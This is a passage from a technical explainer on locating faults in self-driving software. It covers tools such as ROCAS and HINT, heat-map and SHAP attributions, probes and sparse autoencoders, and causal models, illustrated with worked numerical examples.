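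Shaw and colleagues start from the three tasks of ordinary software debugging. Localisation finds the part, message or code responsible, explanation describes how the fault led to the failure, and repair changes the system to prevent the failure. They add a preparatory task, simplification, which removes traffic and periods that play no part in the failure. In the dusk case, this might mean deleting every parked car and all but the last three seconds.

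The biggest gap the researchers found was the lack of a tool that could automatically trace a driving failure to the responsible lines of code. Existing tools traced a failure only as far as a module or a setting, and an engineer had to trace it further. Most also looked for a single cause. The researchers found few studies of failures after deployment, little involvement from industry and few published implementations.

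One reason for the gap is that a standard way to find faults in ordinary software works badly for driving systems. Engineers compare the code that runs in failing and passing tests, and suspect whatever runs mainly in the failures. Most modules in a driving system run in every test, so the comparison rules out very little.

Shaw and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of the study because they considered modular systems easier to explain and more relevant to industrial practice. They noted that many debugging techniques need access to separate modules, and argued that debugging an end-to-end system is largely the same as analysing any other neural network. The exclusion is reasonable for a survey of module-based tools, but it means that the 15 papers offer little guidance on the end-to-end designs that several companies have moved towards.

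### ROCAS

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates much of the search by changing one thing at a time. It is meant for accidents in which a badly chosen setting is at fault. A setting is an adjustable number, such as the minimum gap to another vehicle, and Apollo has 1,114 of them. The tool needs the recorded positions of the car and everything around it, a map, and a copy of the driving software that runs in a simulator. It returns the object that triggered the accident and the setting that allowed it.

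In one of the test accidents, a car running LAV, a research system, stops suddenly in a roundabout. A red truck ahead looks partly like a red traffic light. One of LAV's networks estimates the probability that the car should brake, and the software brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. Near the truck, the estimate stays around 0.2.

ROCAS first recreates the accident in a simulator, then changes the surroundings but not the software. A search algorithm tries small changes to nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and weather, and favours objects that are close to the car and in front of it. It looks for the smallest change that prevents the accident and leaves the events before it mostly unchanged. Here, removing the truck is enough, so the truck is the trigger. ROCAS now has two very similar runs, one with the accident and one without.

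In the next stage, ROCAS compares the messages from the two runs. For a single value, the difference *D* is 0 if the two runs agree and 1 if they don't. For a message with *n* fields, *D* is the average over the fields:

*D* = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ) / *n*

If the messages have different numbers of fields, *D* is 1. Suppose a planning message contains a lane number and a list of path points. If the lane is the same in both runs but half the path points differ, *D* is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Noise makes even identical runs differ slightly, so ROCAS looks for sudden jumps in *D*. Starting from the control commands, it works back through the modules, keeping a link only if the two jumps came at most three seconds apart. It then selects the module with the earliest jump.

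Finally, ROCAS restores the truck and changes only the settings of that module. When it raises the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the car drives through the roundabout. Raising the speed limit setting has no effect. The tool also requires the car to drive almost exactly as it originally did until shortly before the accident, because otherwise keeping the car parked would count as a fix in every case.

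Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, taken from earlier research. ROCAS identified a responsible setting for ten types. The other two types, which covered only seven accidents, had no setting to correct because the software lacked a necessary function, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side. Choosing a module first reduced the number of settings to search by about 86 per cent on average. A search through all the settings found nothing in 12 hours. The set of accidents is less varied than its size suggests, because three of the 12 types account for 116 of them.

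The setting ROCAS finds may not be the root cause. The low threshold turned a small error into an emergency stop, but the error came from a network that partly mistook a truck for a traffic light. A higher threshold might also make the car less likely to brake for a real red light. The researchers ran the changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes and found no new hazards, but these versions were too similar to the originals to show much about other kinds of scene. They acknowledge that ROCAS can help tune a setting but not fix the problem.

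The tool can also find only the triggers it can change. It can vary the colour of a vehicle, but for a pedestrian it can vary only position, direction and speed. In the dusk case, it could raise the sun and show that light matters, but it couldn't test whether a lighter coat on the woman would also matter.

### HINT

HINT, released in July 2026, narrows the search for a fault from a module to the code inside it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built it for Apollo and describe it in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*. It needs a recording of the failed run, a description of the simulated scene, the design documents and the source code. It returns a ranked list of the classes and functions most likely to contain the fault. A class is a unit of code that groups related data and functions.

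A bug that Apollo's developers fixed in 2017 illustrates the problem. A car failed to overtake an almost stationary vehicle because the prediction module expected that vehicle to move into the car's path. The module has more than 29,000 lines of code. The fault was in a filter that was supposed to discard predicted lane changes by nearby vehicles. It didn't check whether a predicted movement was a lane change, so it also discarded correct predictions.

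In its first phase, HINT looks for the faulty module:

1. It aligns the recorded messages in time and uses formal rules, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles, to find when the failure occurred.
2. It reconstructs the scene from above, and a language model turns the picture and the measurements into a written description.
3. A language model proposes modules that may be at fault and chooses a prepared check for each. The check tests whether the module's output makes sense given its inputs, the map and what the later modules did.
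4. The model decides whether an abnormal output was the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, an attempt to compensate for one, or a coincidence. It discards suspects that the evidence contradicts and refines the others.

The second phase searches the code of that module. HINT first narrows the search to the tasks the module would have run in that scene. For each task, one language model reads only the design documents and another reads only the code. Both describe the task under the same four headings: its goal, the conditions under which it should run, its safety constraints and its assumptions. HINT then compares the two descriptions. In the overtaking example, the documents would specify a filter on lane changes, while the code contains a filter on every movement.

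A mismatch may simply mean that the documents are poor, so HINT reduces the score when the evidence is weak. The suspicion score for a task is

*S* = *p*₀ + (*V* − *p*₀) × *R*g × *R*c

where *V* is the size of the worst mismatch, *R*g measures how well the documents support the description, *R*c measures how much of the relevant code HINT managed to read, and *p*₀ is 1 divided by the number of tasks. With ten tasks and a mismatch of 0.9, good evidence (*R*g = 0.8, *R*c = 0.9) gives a score of about 0.68. If *R*g falls to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.32, barely above the 0.3 at which HINT drops a task. It then divides each surviving task's score among the functions involved.

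Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 faults they had inserted into Apollo and nine real bugs from its public history. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which they gave the failure report, the documents and the code. In a second comparison, they also gave Claude Code HINT's prepared checks. The table converts their percentages into numbers of bugs.

| Faulty code located | HINT | Claude Code | Claude Code with HINT's checks |
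|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs, faulty class ranked first (of 9) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Real bugs, faulty class in top five (of 9) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Real bugs, faulty function in top ten (of 9) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Inserted faults, faulty class in top five (of 63) | 42 | 18 | 35 |

The paper's main result is 77.8 per cent "end-to-end Class@5 accuracy" on real bugs, which means that HINT ranked the faulty class among its top five for seven of the nine bugs. "End-to-end" means that HINT itself had to find the module before searching the code, and does not refer to end-to-end driving models. An engineer who read the top five classes would still have had to recognise the fault and repair it.

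Nine bugs are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for seven out of nine runs from 40 to 97 per cent, and HINT's lead over Claude Code is only two bugs. The first-place result is even less reliable, because another table in the paper gives two instead of four for the complete system on the same nine bugs. The inserted faults are better evidence that the structured search helps, although real bugs may be harder to recognise than inserted ones. The fixes for the nine bugs are also public, so some of them may have been in the language models' training data.

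The tests contain no perception faults, so they cover neither the Tempe misclassifications nor the missing pedestrian at dusk. They also contain no failures that came more than five seconds after the faulty behaviour. HINT assumes that one module is mainly responsible for a failure. Even so, it does something that Shaw and colleagues had found no tool to do, and it could save an engineer from reading tens of thousands of lines.

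### Where the search breaks down

The search assumes that the first wrong value points to the fault, but a car's actions change what its sensors detect next. Suppose a localisation error moves the car 20 centimetres to the left, and a lamp post then hides the woman for half a second. The first value that looks seriously wrong is in the object list, although perception has worked properly. During one drive, the modules may run thousands of times, each time affecting the next sensor readings. Changing the scene has similar side effects. In an example from Shaw and colleagues, one vehicle delays another. If an engineer removes the first vehicle, the second may meet the test car at a different moment, and the failure may disappear for a reason unrelated to the fault.

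A recording may also lack the signal an engineer needs. If the company saved the object list but not the confidence scores behind it, an engineer can't tell whether the network missed the woman or detected her with a score just below the threshold. They can run the network again on the saved images, but only if they still have the same version and the images are complete. Recording more signals can take little work when engineers have access to the code. Although LAV had no standard system for messages between its parts, Feng and colleagues needed only two hours to record the data passing between them. An outside investigator usually can't do this after a crash.

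Some failures do not recur in a replay, because small differences in the order and timing of messages, or in how the computer schedules its work, can change the result. If the original failure appears in only one replay out of 20, a single successful replay after a change is almost no evidence that the change fixed it. The engineer would need 59 successes in a row, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the change had made no difference (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). Zheng and colleagues ran every test case at least three times to reduce this problem, so HINT's results provide little evidence about intermittent faults. The simulator can also contain bugs. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which generates difficult traffic scenes to expose bugs, found 34, including three in CARLA, the simulator that ROCAS and HINT both use in their tests.

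End-to-end models remove most of the signals the search depends on. ROCAS can still identify the object that triggered a failure, because this only requires changing the scene and observing the car, but it can't identify a module or a setting. HINT needs separate modules and documents that describe what each task should do, and nobody writes such documents for the middle layers of a network. If the model produces an object list, it helps only when the planned path depends on it. In the dusk case, engineers could show that a lighter coat removes the delay, but they would have to examine the network to find out whether it failed to detect the woman or detected her and drove on.

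## Heat maps, feature rankings and probes of the neural network

The two possible faults in the network need different repairs. More dusk scenes in the training data might help if the network failed to detect the woman, but not if it detected her and drove on. Many engineers start with an attribution, a score for how much each input, or each region of an image, contributed to an output. Grad-CAM shows these scores as a heat map, and SHAP gives each input a score so that engineers can rank the inputs.

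### How Grad-CAM and SHAP work

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. To explain a braking score *y*, an engineer takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer.
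2. For each position (*i*, *j*) in each map, compute the gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), which is how fast the score would rise if that number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the *Z* positions in a map to get its weight: *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).
4. Add up the weighted maps and replace negative totals with zero: *L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)). Stretched over the image, *L* is the heat map.

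Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.2 and −0.1. Where the woman stands, their values are 3 and 1, so *L* is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. At a bright shop window behind her, their values are 0.5 and 2, so the total is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the heat map shows zero. The window lowered the braking score and may have delayed the brakes, but the engineer would need a second heat map, for −*y*, to find it.

SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced, divides an output among the inputs so that the shares add up. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

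*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs. This amounts to adding the inputs one at a time, noting how much the output rises when *i* arrives, and averaging over all possible orders.

Suppose a braking score depends on two cues, the outline of a pedestrian (A) and the white van from the test track (B). The score is 0.1 with neither cue, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

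| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A receives 0.5 and B receives 0.3. Together with the starting value of 0.1, they make up the full 0.9.

Engineers cannot use these shares to predict what happens when a cue disappears. If the car brakes whenever the score exceeds 0.55, an engineer might subtract the van's 0.3 from 0.9, get 0.6 and conclude that the car would brake without the van. But the actual score without the van is 0.5, so the car would not brake. The two cues together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley rule splits the extra amount between them without showing that it exists. Priyadershi and colleagues were referring to this kind of gap when they objected that a ranking does not show what caused what.

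Calculating the shares exactly requires the network's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Engineers therefore estimate them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes methods such as sampling combinations and fitting a weighted linear regression. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original general-purpose estimate assumes that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Inputs on a road are rarely independent, so an estimate may include combinations such as heavy rain on a dry road, for which the network's output means very little.

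### Finding a model that relies on the wrong cue

Engineers often use attributions to check whether a network responds to the parts of the scene that matter. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) compared a steering model's heat maps during its adaptation to Australian highways to see whether the model attended to suitable road features. Some papers, such as *PRIMEDrive-CoT* (2025), go further and treat Grad-CAM maps centred on vehicles and pedestrians as validation of the reasoning behind the model's decisions.

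The concern behind such checks predates current models. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) described how a network that learns by copying a driver can mistake an effect of the driver's action for its cause. In the standard illustration, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells, the training images include an indicator that lights up when the car brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings very well, but when the indicator is unavailable, the network fails to brake for a pedestrian. Without the indicator as an input during training, the network would have had to learn from the pedestrian, so more information can lead to worse driving. De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy but tested it only in simplified settings.

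*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists related faults. A network that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that receives past observations may learn to repeat its last action. Researchers disagree about the cause. One earlier paper instead attributed the fault to a shift in the data, which occurs when the network's own actions take the car into situations that the recordings don't cover. No fix for one form of the fault has been shown to work on another, so engineers still have to look for each form.

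In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in SparseDrive, an end-to-end research model. SparseDrive stores each detected road user as a separate set of numbers, so the researchers could delete one, recompute the plan and measure how far the plan moved. A large movement doesn't show that the model is wrong to use the object, since deleting the car in front should change the plan. The researchers therefore used each object's position, speed and type to calculate how plausible it was that the object could affect the automated car. An object with a large influence *I* and a low plausibility *ρ* gets a high score, *I* × (1 − *ρ*), which they adjust for how much the object's influence varies between settings.

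On average, objects that could affect the car moved SparseDrive's plan 9.5 times as far as objects that could not. In some frames, however, an irrelevant roadside object moved the plan as much as a relevant vehicle did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the model's usual error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

The method can underrate objects that matter for pedestrian safety. It would give a low plausibility to a parked van outside the car's path, but a careful driver slows down beside one because somebody may step out from behind it. An engineer who suppressed every object the method flagged could remove useful responses along with faulty ones.

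### Tests of heat maps and rankings

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing heat maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, either in a single layer or in successive layers starting from the output, and comparing the heat maps before and after. For the function *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, a gradient explanation is the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it must change when the weights change. If a heat map hardly changes after all the learned weights have been replaced, it can't help engineers debug the network. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels.

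*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, produced heat maps that did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Plain Grad-CAM passed the test for this dependence. Some of the failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which looks convincing because it traces the objects in the picture.

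Later researchers adopted the test and repaired some of the methods. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), one established method still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, and a modified version removed most of the outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that a method could work on some detectors but fail on another, so engineers need to run the test on their own network. The test takes little effort, and newer work such as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) routinely includes it.

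Passing the test shows only that the map depends on what the network learned. Two methods can both pass and still disagree, because they measure different things. Suppose either of two cues is enough to raise a braking score from 0 to its maximum of 1, and both are present. A slight change to either cue doesn't change the score, so a gradient method scores both cues at zero. The Shapley rule gives each of them 0.5. An engineer could conclude from the first result that neither cue matters, or from the second that both matter equally, without learning from either that the car would brake with only one cue present.

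*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compared two kinds of heat map, a plain gradient map and Grad-CAM, on a network with a known fault. The network had learned to associate a white square in the corner of a picture with the label "automobile". On pictures with the square, the hottest point fell inside it 96 per cent of the time for the gradient map and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the hottest point fell in the same place 56 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively. The book favours Grad-CAM because the network still depends on that corner when it is empty. But somebody who did not know about the square would have seen a hot patch on an ordinary corner and might well have dismissed it as noise.

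In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial cues to training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on those cues. They then checked whether attributions, tests for chosen concepts, or rankings of the most influential training examples would reveal a cue to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues with no visible shape, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a false cue when it did not.

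In a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect an unknown cue, and argued that some may be effective. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) shows that the problem remains. It describes networks trained on pictures of pets in which the background usually indicated the species. Their heat maps were well concentrated, yet swapping the background changed about 74 per cent of the predictions. When the background no longer matched the species, the networks did no better than chance.

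A heat map centred on the pedestrian is weak evidence that the van did not affect the network's output. A heat map that highlights the van is more useful, because the engineer can remove the van and run the test again.

### Outputs that engineers can read

UniAD, a widely studied end-to-end research model, outputs detected objects, predicted movements and a map of occupied space. Its designers trained each stage to match labelled recordings. Its learned planner uses the internal features behind these outputs, and a final step moves the path away from space that the model predicts will be occupied.

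Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested how much of this information the planner uses. He froze UniAD and replaced its planner with 16 textbook planners with hand-written rules, which used only the readable outputs and basic data such as the car's speed. He tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as camera images, adds other cars, and scores each run from 0 to 100 for progress, safety and comfort.

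Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own, and the best raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8. In one run, UniAD detected a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its planner kept going and hit the car after four seconds. The best textbook planner used the same detection network and drove around the car. UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs, and the best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those.

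Look attributes these 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. This is reasonable, although the two cars received different images once their paths diverged, so the detections were not identical throughout. The other 151 crashes remain unexplained. The textbook planner also failed in those runs, but the cause could be poor detections or its own limits. The textbook planner brought no improvement against cars that steered straight at it.

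In other comparisons, too, much of the trouble arises after perception. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares two models with nearly identical perception parts but different planners. Their driving scores were 61.37 and 44.31. The researchers gave the better model some of the other's features step by step. After they changed how it used the route and the movements of other vehicles, 14.08 points of the gap remained, so they looked for the cause in how the models plan the car's own path.

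Conversely, a model can score well while making little use of its perception. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), researchers trained a simple planner to recognise the road layout as an extra task. Its planned paths were then further from the human driver's and its collision figures got worse, but it hit the kerb much less often. An engineer who looked only at the usual scores would have concluded that the map was useless. *MAP* (2025) criticises earlier work for either making too little use of the model's map output or never examining what it contributes.

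Some designs use object detection and similar outputs only during training. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses object detection and image labelling to train a compact driving model that needs neither on the road. This may make the model more robust, but engineers investigating why a car stopped late would have no object list to consult.

### Linear probes

When a network has no readable output, engineers can try to extract one. A linear probe is a small classifier that they train on the network's internal numbers while leaving the network unchanged. If *h* is the list of numbers at one layer, the probe computes *Wh* + *b* and picks the answer with the highest score, for example "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The engineer fits *W* and *b* on labelled scenes and tests them on new ones. Because the probe is so simple, high accuracy suggests that most of the processing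 needed to represent the pedestrian took place in the network rather than in the probe.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used probes to distinguish the two faults in the dusk case. They took six small models that answer questions about images, one of them adapted for driving, and generated simulated scenes that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They call it a perceptual failure if the probe fails, and a cognitive failure if the probe succeeds but the model still answers wrongly.

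Both kinds of failure occurred. Probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at up to 20 metres but did worse at 30 to 50 metres, and they often failed to identify which way a pedestrian was facing. Adapting a model for driving made little difference. Nearly all the study's tests avoided night scenes, and the models answered questions rather than planning a path, so the study doesn't show how often either failure delays braking at dusk.

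A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the network's internal numbers along the direction the probe had found and asked for a new description of the scene. In one case, a person crossing a rural road disappeared from the description, while the red barn and the cornfields stayed. The change also unintentionally turned a stop sign into a yield sign.

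In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied probes to models that drive in simulation or predict traffic. These models receive the positions of other vehicles directly, so the results concern planning, not detection from images. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They compared the results with those of probes trained on the raw input, because a probe may succeed just by using information that was already in the input.

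Before collisions, the signal for nearby vehicles was weak until the last second, when it rose sharply, too late for the car to avoid the crash. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made the task easier. This suggests that the models relied on traffic as a cue for where to drive.

The researchers then altered the internal prediction for one vehicle, either to put it on a collision course or to correct a mistake. A second probe, trained to read the car's own plan, showed a change in 113 of 181 cases across the three models. This is good evidence that the predictions influence planning. However, Jeon and colleagues measured the altered plan only through the probe and did not have the car drive it. Only 34 of the cases involved correcting a mistake, which developers would most want to know about.

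### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests only for features an engineer has chosen in advance. Older concept-based explanations have the same limit. Engineers collect examples with and without a chosen concept, find the direction that separates them inside the network, and calculate how strongly the output changes along it. *Words in Motion* (2024) used pairs of opposite features in this way to build control vectors, which shift a motion-prediction network's forecasts when engineers add them to its activations.

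A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find concepts without engineers specifying them first. It approximates the internal numbers *x* as a combination of learned patterns, *x* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the patterns and the entries of *z*, called features, record how strongly each pattern is present. Training minimises the difference between *x* and *Dz* while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things. Engineers name each feature after inspecting the scenes that activate it most strongly.

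In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS scores many possible paths on separate qualities, such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Features that responded to a car ahead affected all of these scores, including the one for traffic lights. The researchers think the model learned this from recordings in which a car close ahead often meant a junction, and the association could fail at a red light with no car waiting. Removing iPad's rear camera made no difference to its features, so the camera appeared to contribute nothing.

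They then set three GTRS features to zero and measured the driving again.

| Measure (higher is better) | With the autoencoder | After removing three features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

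The original model, without an autoencoder, had scored 0.524, so part of the gain only recovered what was lost by adding the autoencoder. The car also made less progress, so more cautious driving may explain some of the remaining gain. The experiment shows that the three features influence the choice of path, but not that anyone understood them, because Motzkus and Bernhard chose the main one for its bad effect on several scores and never identified what it represented. The suspicious link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score involved a different feature, which they left in place.

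Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested more directly whether the names fit. They trained a planner that uses one front camera, the car's past motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. Groups of features matched the instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy, but the planner received the instruction as an input, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The image alone explained 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its combination with the other inputs explained another 18.5 per cent.

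The researchers edited images to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. They then amplified those features one at a time in other scenes and measured the planned braking. If a feature represented a reason to stop, the two experiments should have agreed in direction. They did in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explained about 3 per cent of the differences in braking. An engineer could not rely on any one of these features to explain a late stop.

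A small add-on that used the features to correct the planner's choice of path reduced the planner's average displacement error (the mean distance between the planned path and the one driven) by 3.44 per cent. The add-on achieved 80 per cent of that improvement when it used the planner's ordinary internal numbers instead, so the autoencoder added little. All of these tests were open-loop.

*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) has extended the sparse autoencoder approach to networks that predict how a whole scene will develop. For now, though, sparse autoencoders are better at suggesting what to test than at establishing why a car did something.

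### Modular and end-to-end designs

Supporters of modular systems argue that engineers can test each part against ground truth and replace it separately. Motzkus and Bernhard, who work with end-to-end models themselves, acknowledge that without clear interfaces, developers fall back on repeatedly adding data and retraining, guided mainly by guesswork. *PlanT* (2022) offered an early alternative, a learned planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. The paper presented the planner as explainable and reported that it drove significantly better than the leading image-based models of the time.

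Supporters of end-to-end designs reply that the interface is a source of error. An object list might contain the woman's position and speed but not the glance over her shoulder that shows she is about to cross, so a planner limited to the list can't use the glance, even if the list is easy to check. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) presents joint training of the whole chain as a remedy for the limits of separate parts. It also found that compressing the perception data before planning made driving more robust. Compression leaves engineers fewer numbers to examine, but those numbers still have no agreed meaning.

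Much of the disagreement is about whether a planner can receive information that engineers can't read. Replaying a scene with a corrected object list is conclusive only if the planner receives nothing else, and UniAD's planner also receives unlabelled features. Modular designs therefore currently allow considerably more inspection, at least between modules. Inside the perception module, engineers still need the same heat maps and probes.

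It is less clear how this openness affects driving quality. Look's best textbook planner beat UniAD and three other learned models on the same scenarios, but another learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 against the planner's 41.8. Some learned models have scored even higher in other versions of the simulator, but those results are not directly comparable. None of these research models is a commercial system, so the ranking doesn't show which design a robotaxi company should choose.

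A company can use the modular test on an end-to-end model, provided the model produces an object list. In the dusk case, an engineer could give the recorded list to a simple rule-based planner. If that planner would have braked a second earlier than the learned planner did, the woman was on the list in time and the fault is probably in the learned planner. If it would have braked equally late, the engineer should check the detections first, and a probe can help to find out whether the network had encoded her presence before she appeared on the list.

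## Causal models and what-if tests

When a car misses more pedestrians in glare, the glare may not be the cause, since glare and missed detections could both be common at night. To choose a repair, an engineer has to find out whether the car would miss fewer pedestrians if the glare were reduced and everything else stayed the same.

### Observing, intervening and looking back

Suppose a company tests its car on 1,000 scenes, half at night and half by day. Glare occurs in 80 per cent of the night scenes and 20 per cent of the day scenes. The car fails to detect the pedestrian in 10 per cent of night scenes and 2 per cent of day scenes, whether or not there is glare.

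| | Night scenes | Day scenes | All scenes | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With glare | 400 (40 misses) | 100 (2 misses) | 500 (42 misses) | 8.4% |
| Without glare | 100 (10 misses) | 400 (8 misses) | 500 (18 misses) | 3.6% |

Adding or removing glare does not change the miss rate, although glare appears to more than double the risk in the last column. If the engineers force glare into every scene by shining a lamp at the camera, the 500 night scenes still produce 50 misses and the 500 day scenes still produce 10, so the miss rate is 6 per cent. The rate is also 6 per cent if they remove glare from every scene with a perfect lens hood.

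The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that separates these cases. P(miss | glare) is the probability of a miss in scenes where glare happens to occur, and P(miss | do(glare)) is the probability when somebody forces glare to occur:

P(miss | glare) = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.084

P(miss | do(glare)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.06

The calculations differ only in how much weight they give to night. Four out of five scenes with glare happen at night, but switching on a lamp doesn't change the time of day. Night is a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes one of them look like the cause of the other.

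*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) arranges causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels: association (what do we see?), intervention (what if we do this?) and counterfactuals (what if we had acted differently?). Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Recorded data alone, however much there is, therefore isn't enough to answer a question about an intervention. The calculation above worked because it added the assumption that time of day was the only thing affecting both glare and misses.

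Mistaking a correlation for a cause can make a car worse at detecting objects. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) gives the example of a camera that misses 5.5 per cent of objects overall but only 4.8 per cent in strong light. Strong light mostly occurs in sunshine, when objects are easier to detect anyway. Within each kind of weather, the camera misses a larger share of objects in strong light than in medium light. An engineer who looked only at the overall figures might add software that brightens the images, which would raise the miss rate to 5.66 per cent. Shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39 per cent. The researchers made up the probabilities, so the example shows how the mistake happens but not how large its effect would be in a real car.

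A developer investigating a single failure asks a counterfactual question, such as whether a car that missed a pedestrian at night would have detected her by day. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) outlines Pearl's three-step procedure for such questions. The developer infers the likely state of everything unobserved from what happened, changes the one variable of interest, and computes the new outcome.

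Suppose each scene has a hidden score *U*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the car misses the pedestrian if *U* is below 0.10 at night or below 0.02 by day. A miss at night shows that *U* was below 0.10. A fifth of those values are also below 0.02, so there is an 80 per cent chance that the car would have detected the pedestrian in the same scene by day. If misses at night and by day instead depend on independent chance events, the chance is 98 per cent. Both versions predict miss rates of 10 per cent at night and 2 per cent by day, so an experiment that uses different scenes for night and day can't show which version is right.

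Pearl points out that doctors can't re-run a drug trial on the same patients without the drug. Engineers are better off because they can replay the same scene in a simulator and change only the light.

### Building a structural causal model

A structural causal model consists of a graph of causes and effects and a rule for each effect. For the glare example, the rules could be:

- Night = *U*₁
- Glare = *g*(Night, *U*₂)
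- Miss = *m*(Night, *U*₃)

The *U* terms stand for everything the model leaves out. To compute do(glare), an engineer deletes the rule for glare, sets glare to "present" and leaves the other rules alone. Glare doesn't appear in the rule for misses, so the miss rate stays the same. The model's most important claim is that glare has no direct influence on misses, which is why no arrow runs from one to the other. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) explains that a missing arrow rules out direct influence, whereas an arrow only allows for it.

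Experts can draw the graph from what they know about cars and roads. ISO 21448 offers a starting list of scene factors but, according to Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, no concrete method for modelling them. Koopmann and colleagues propose one and apply it to slippery roads:

1. Define the condition so that engineers can measure it. The researchers count friction as reduced when its coefficient is 0.4 or less. Such thresholds can be contentious. An American glossary counts rain as heavy above 7.6 millimetres an hour, and the German weather service above 10.
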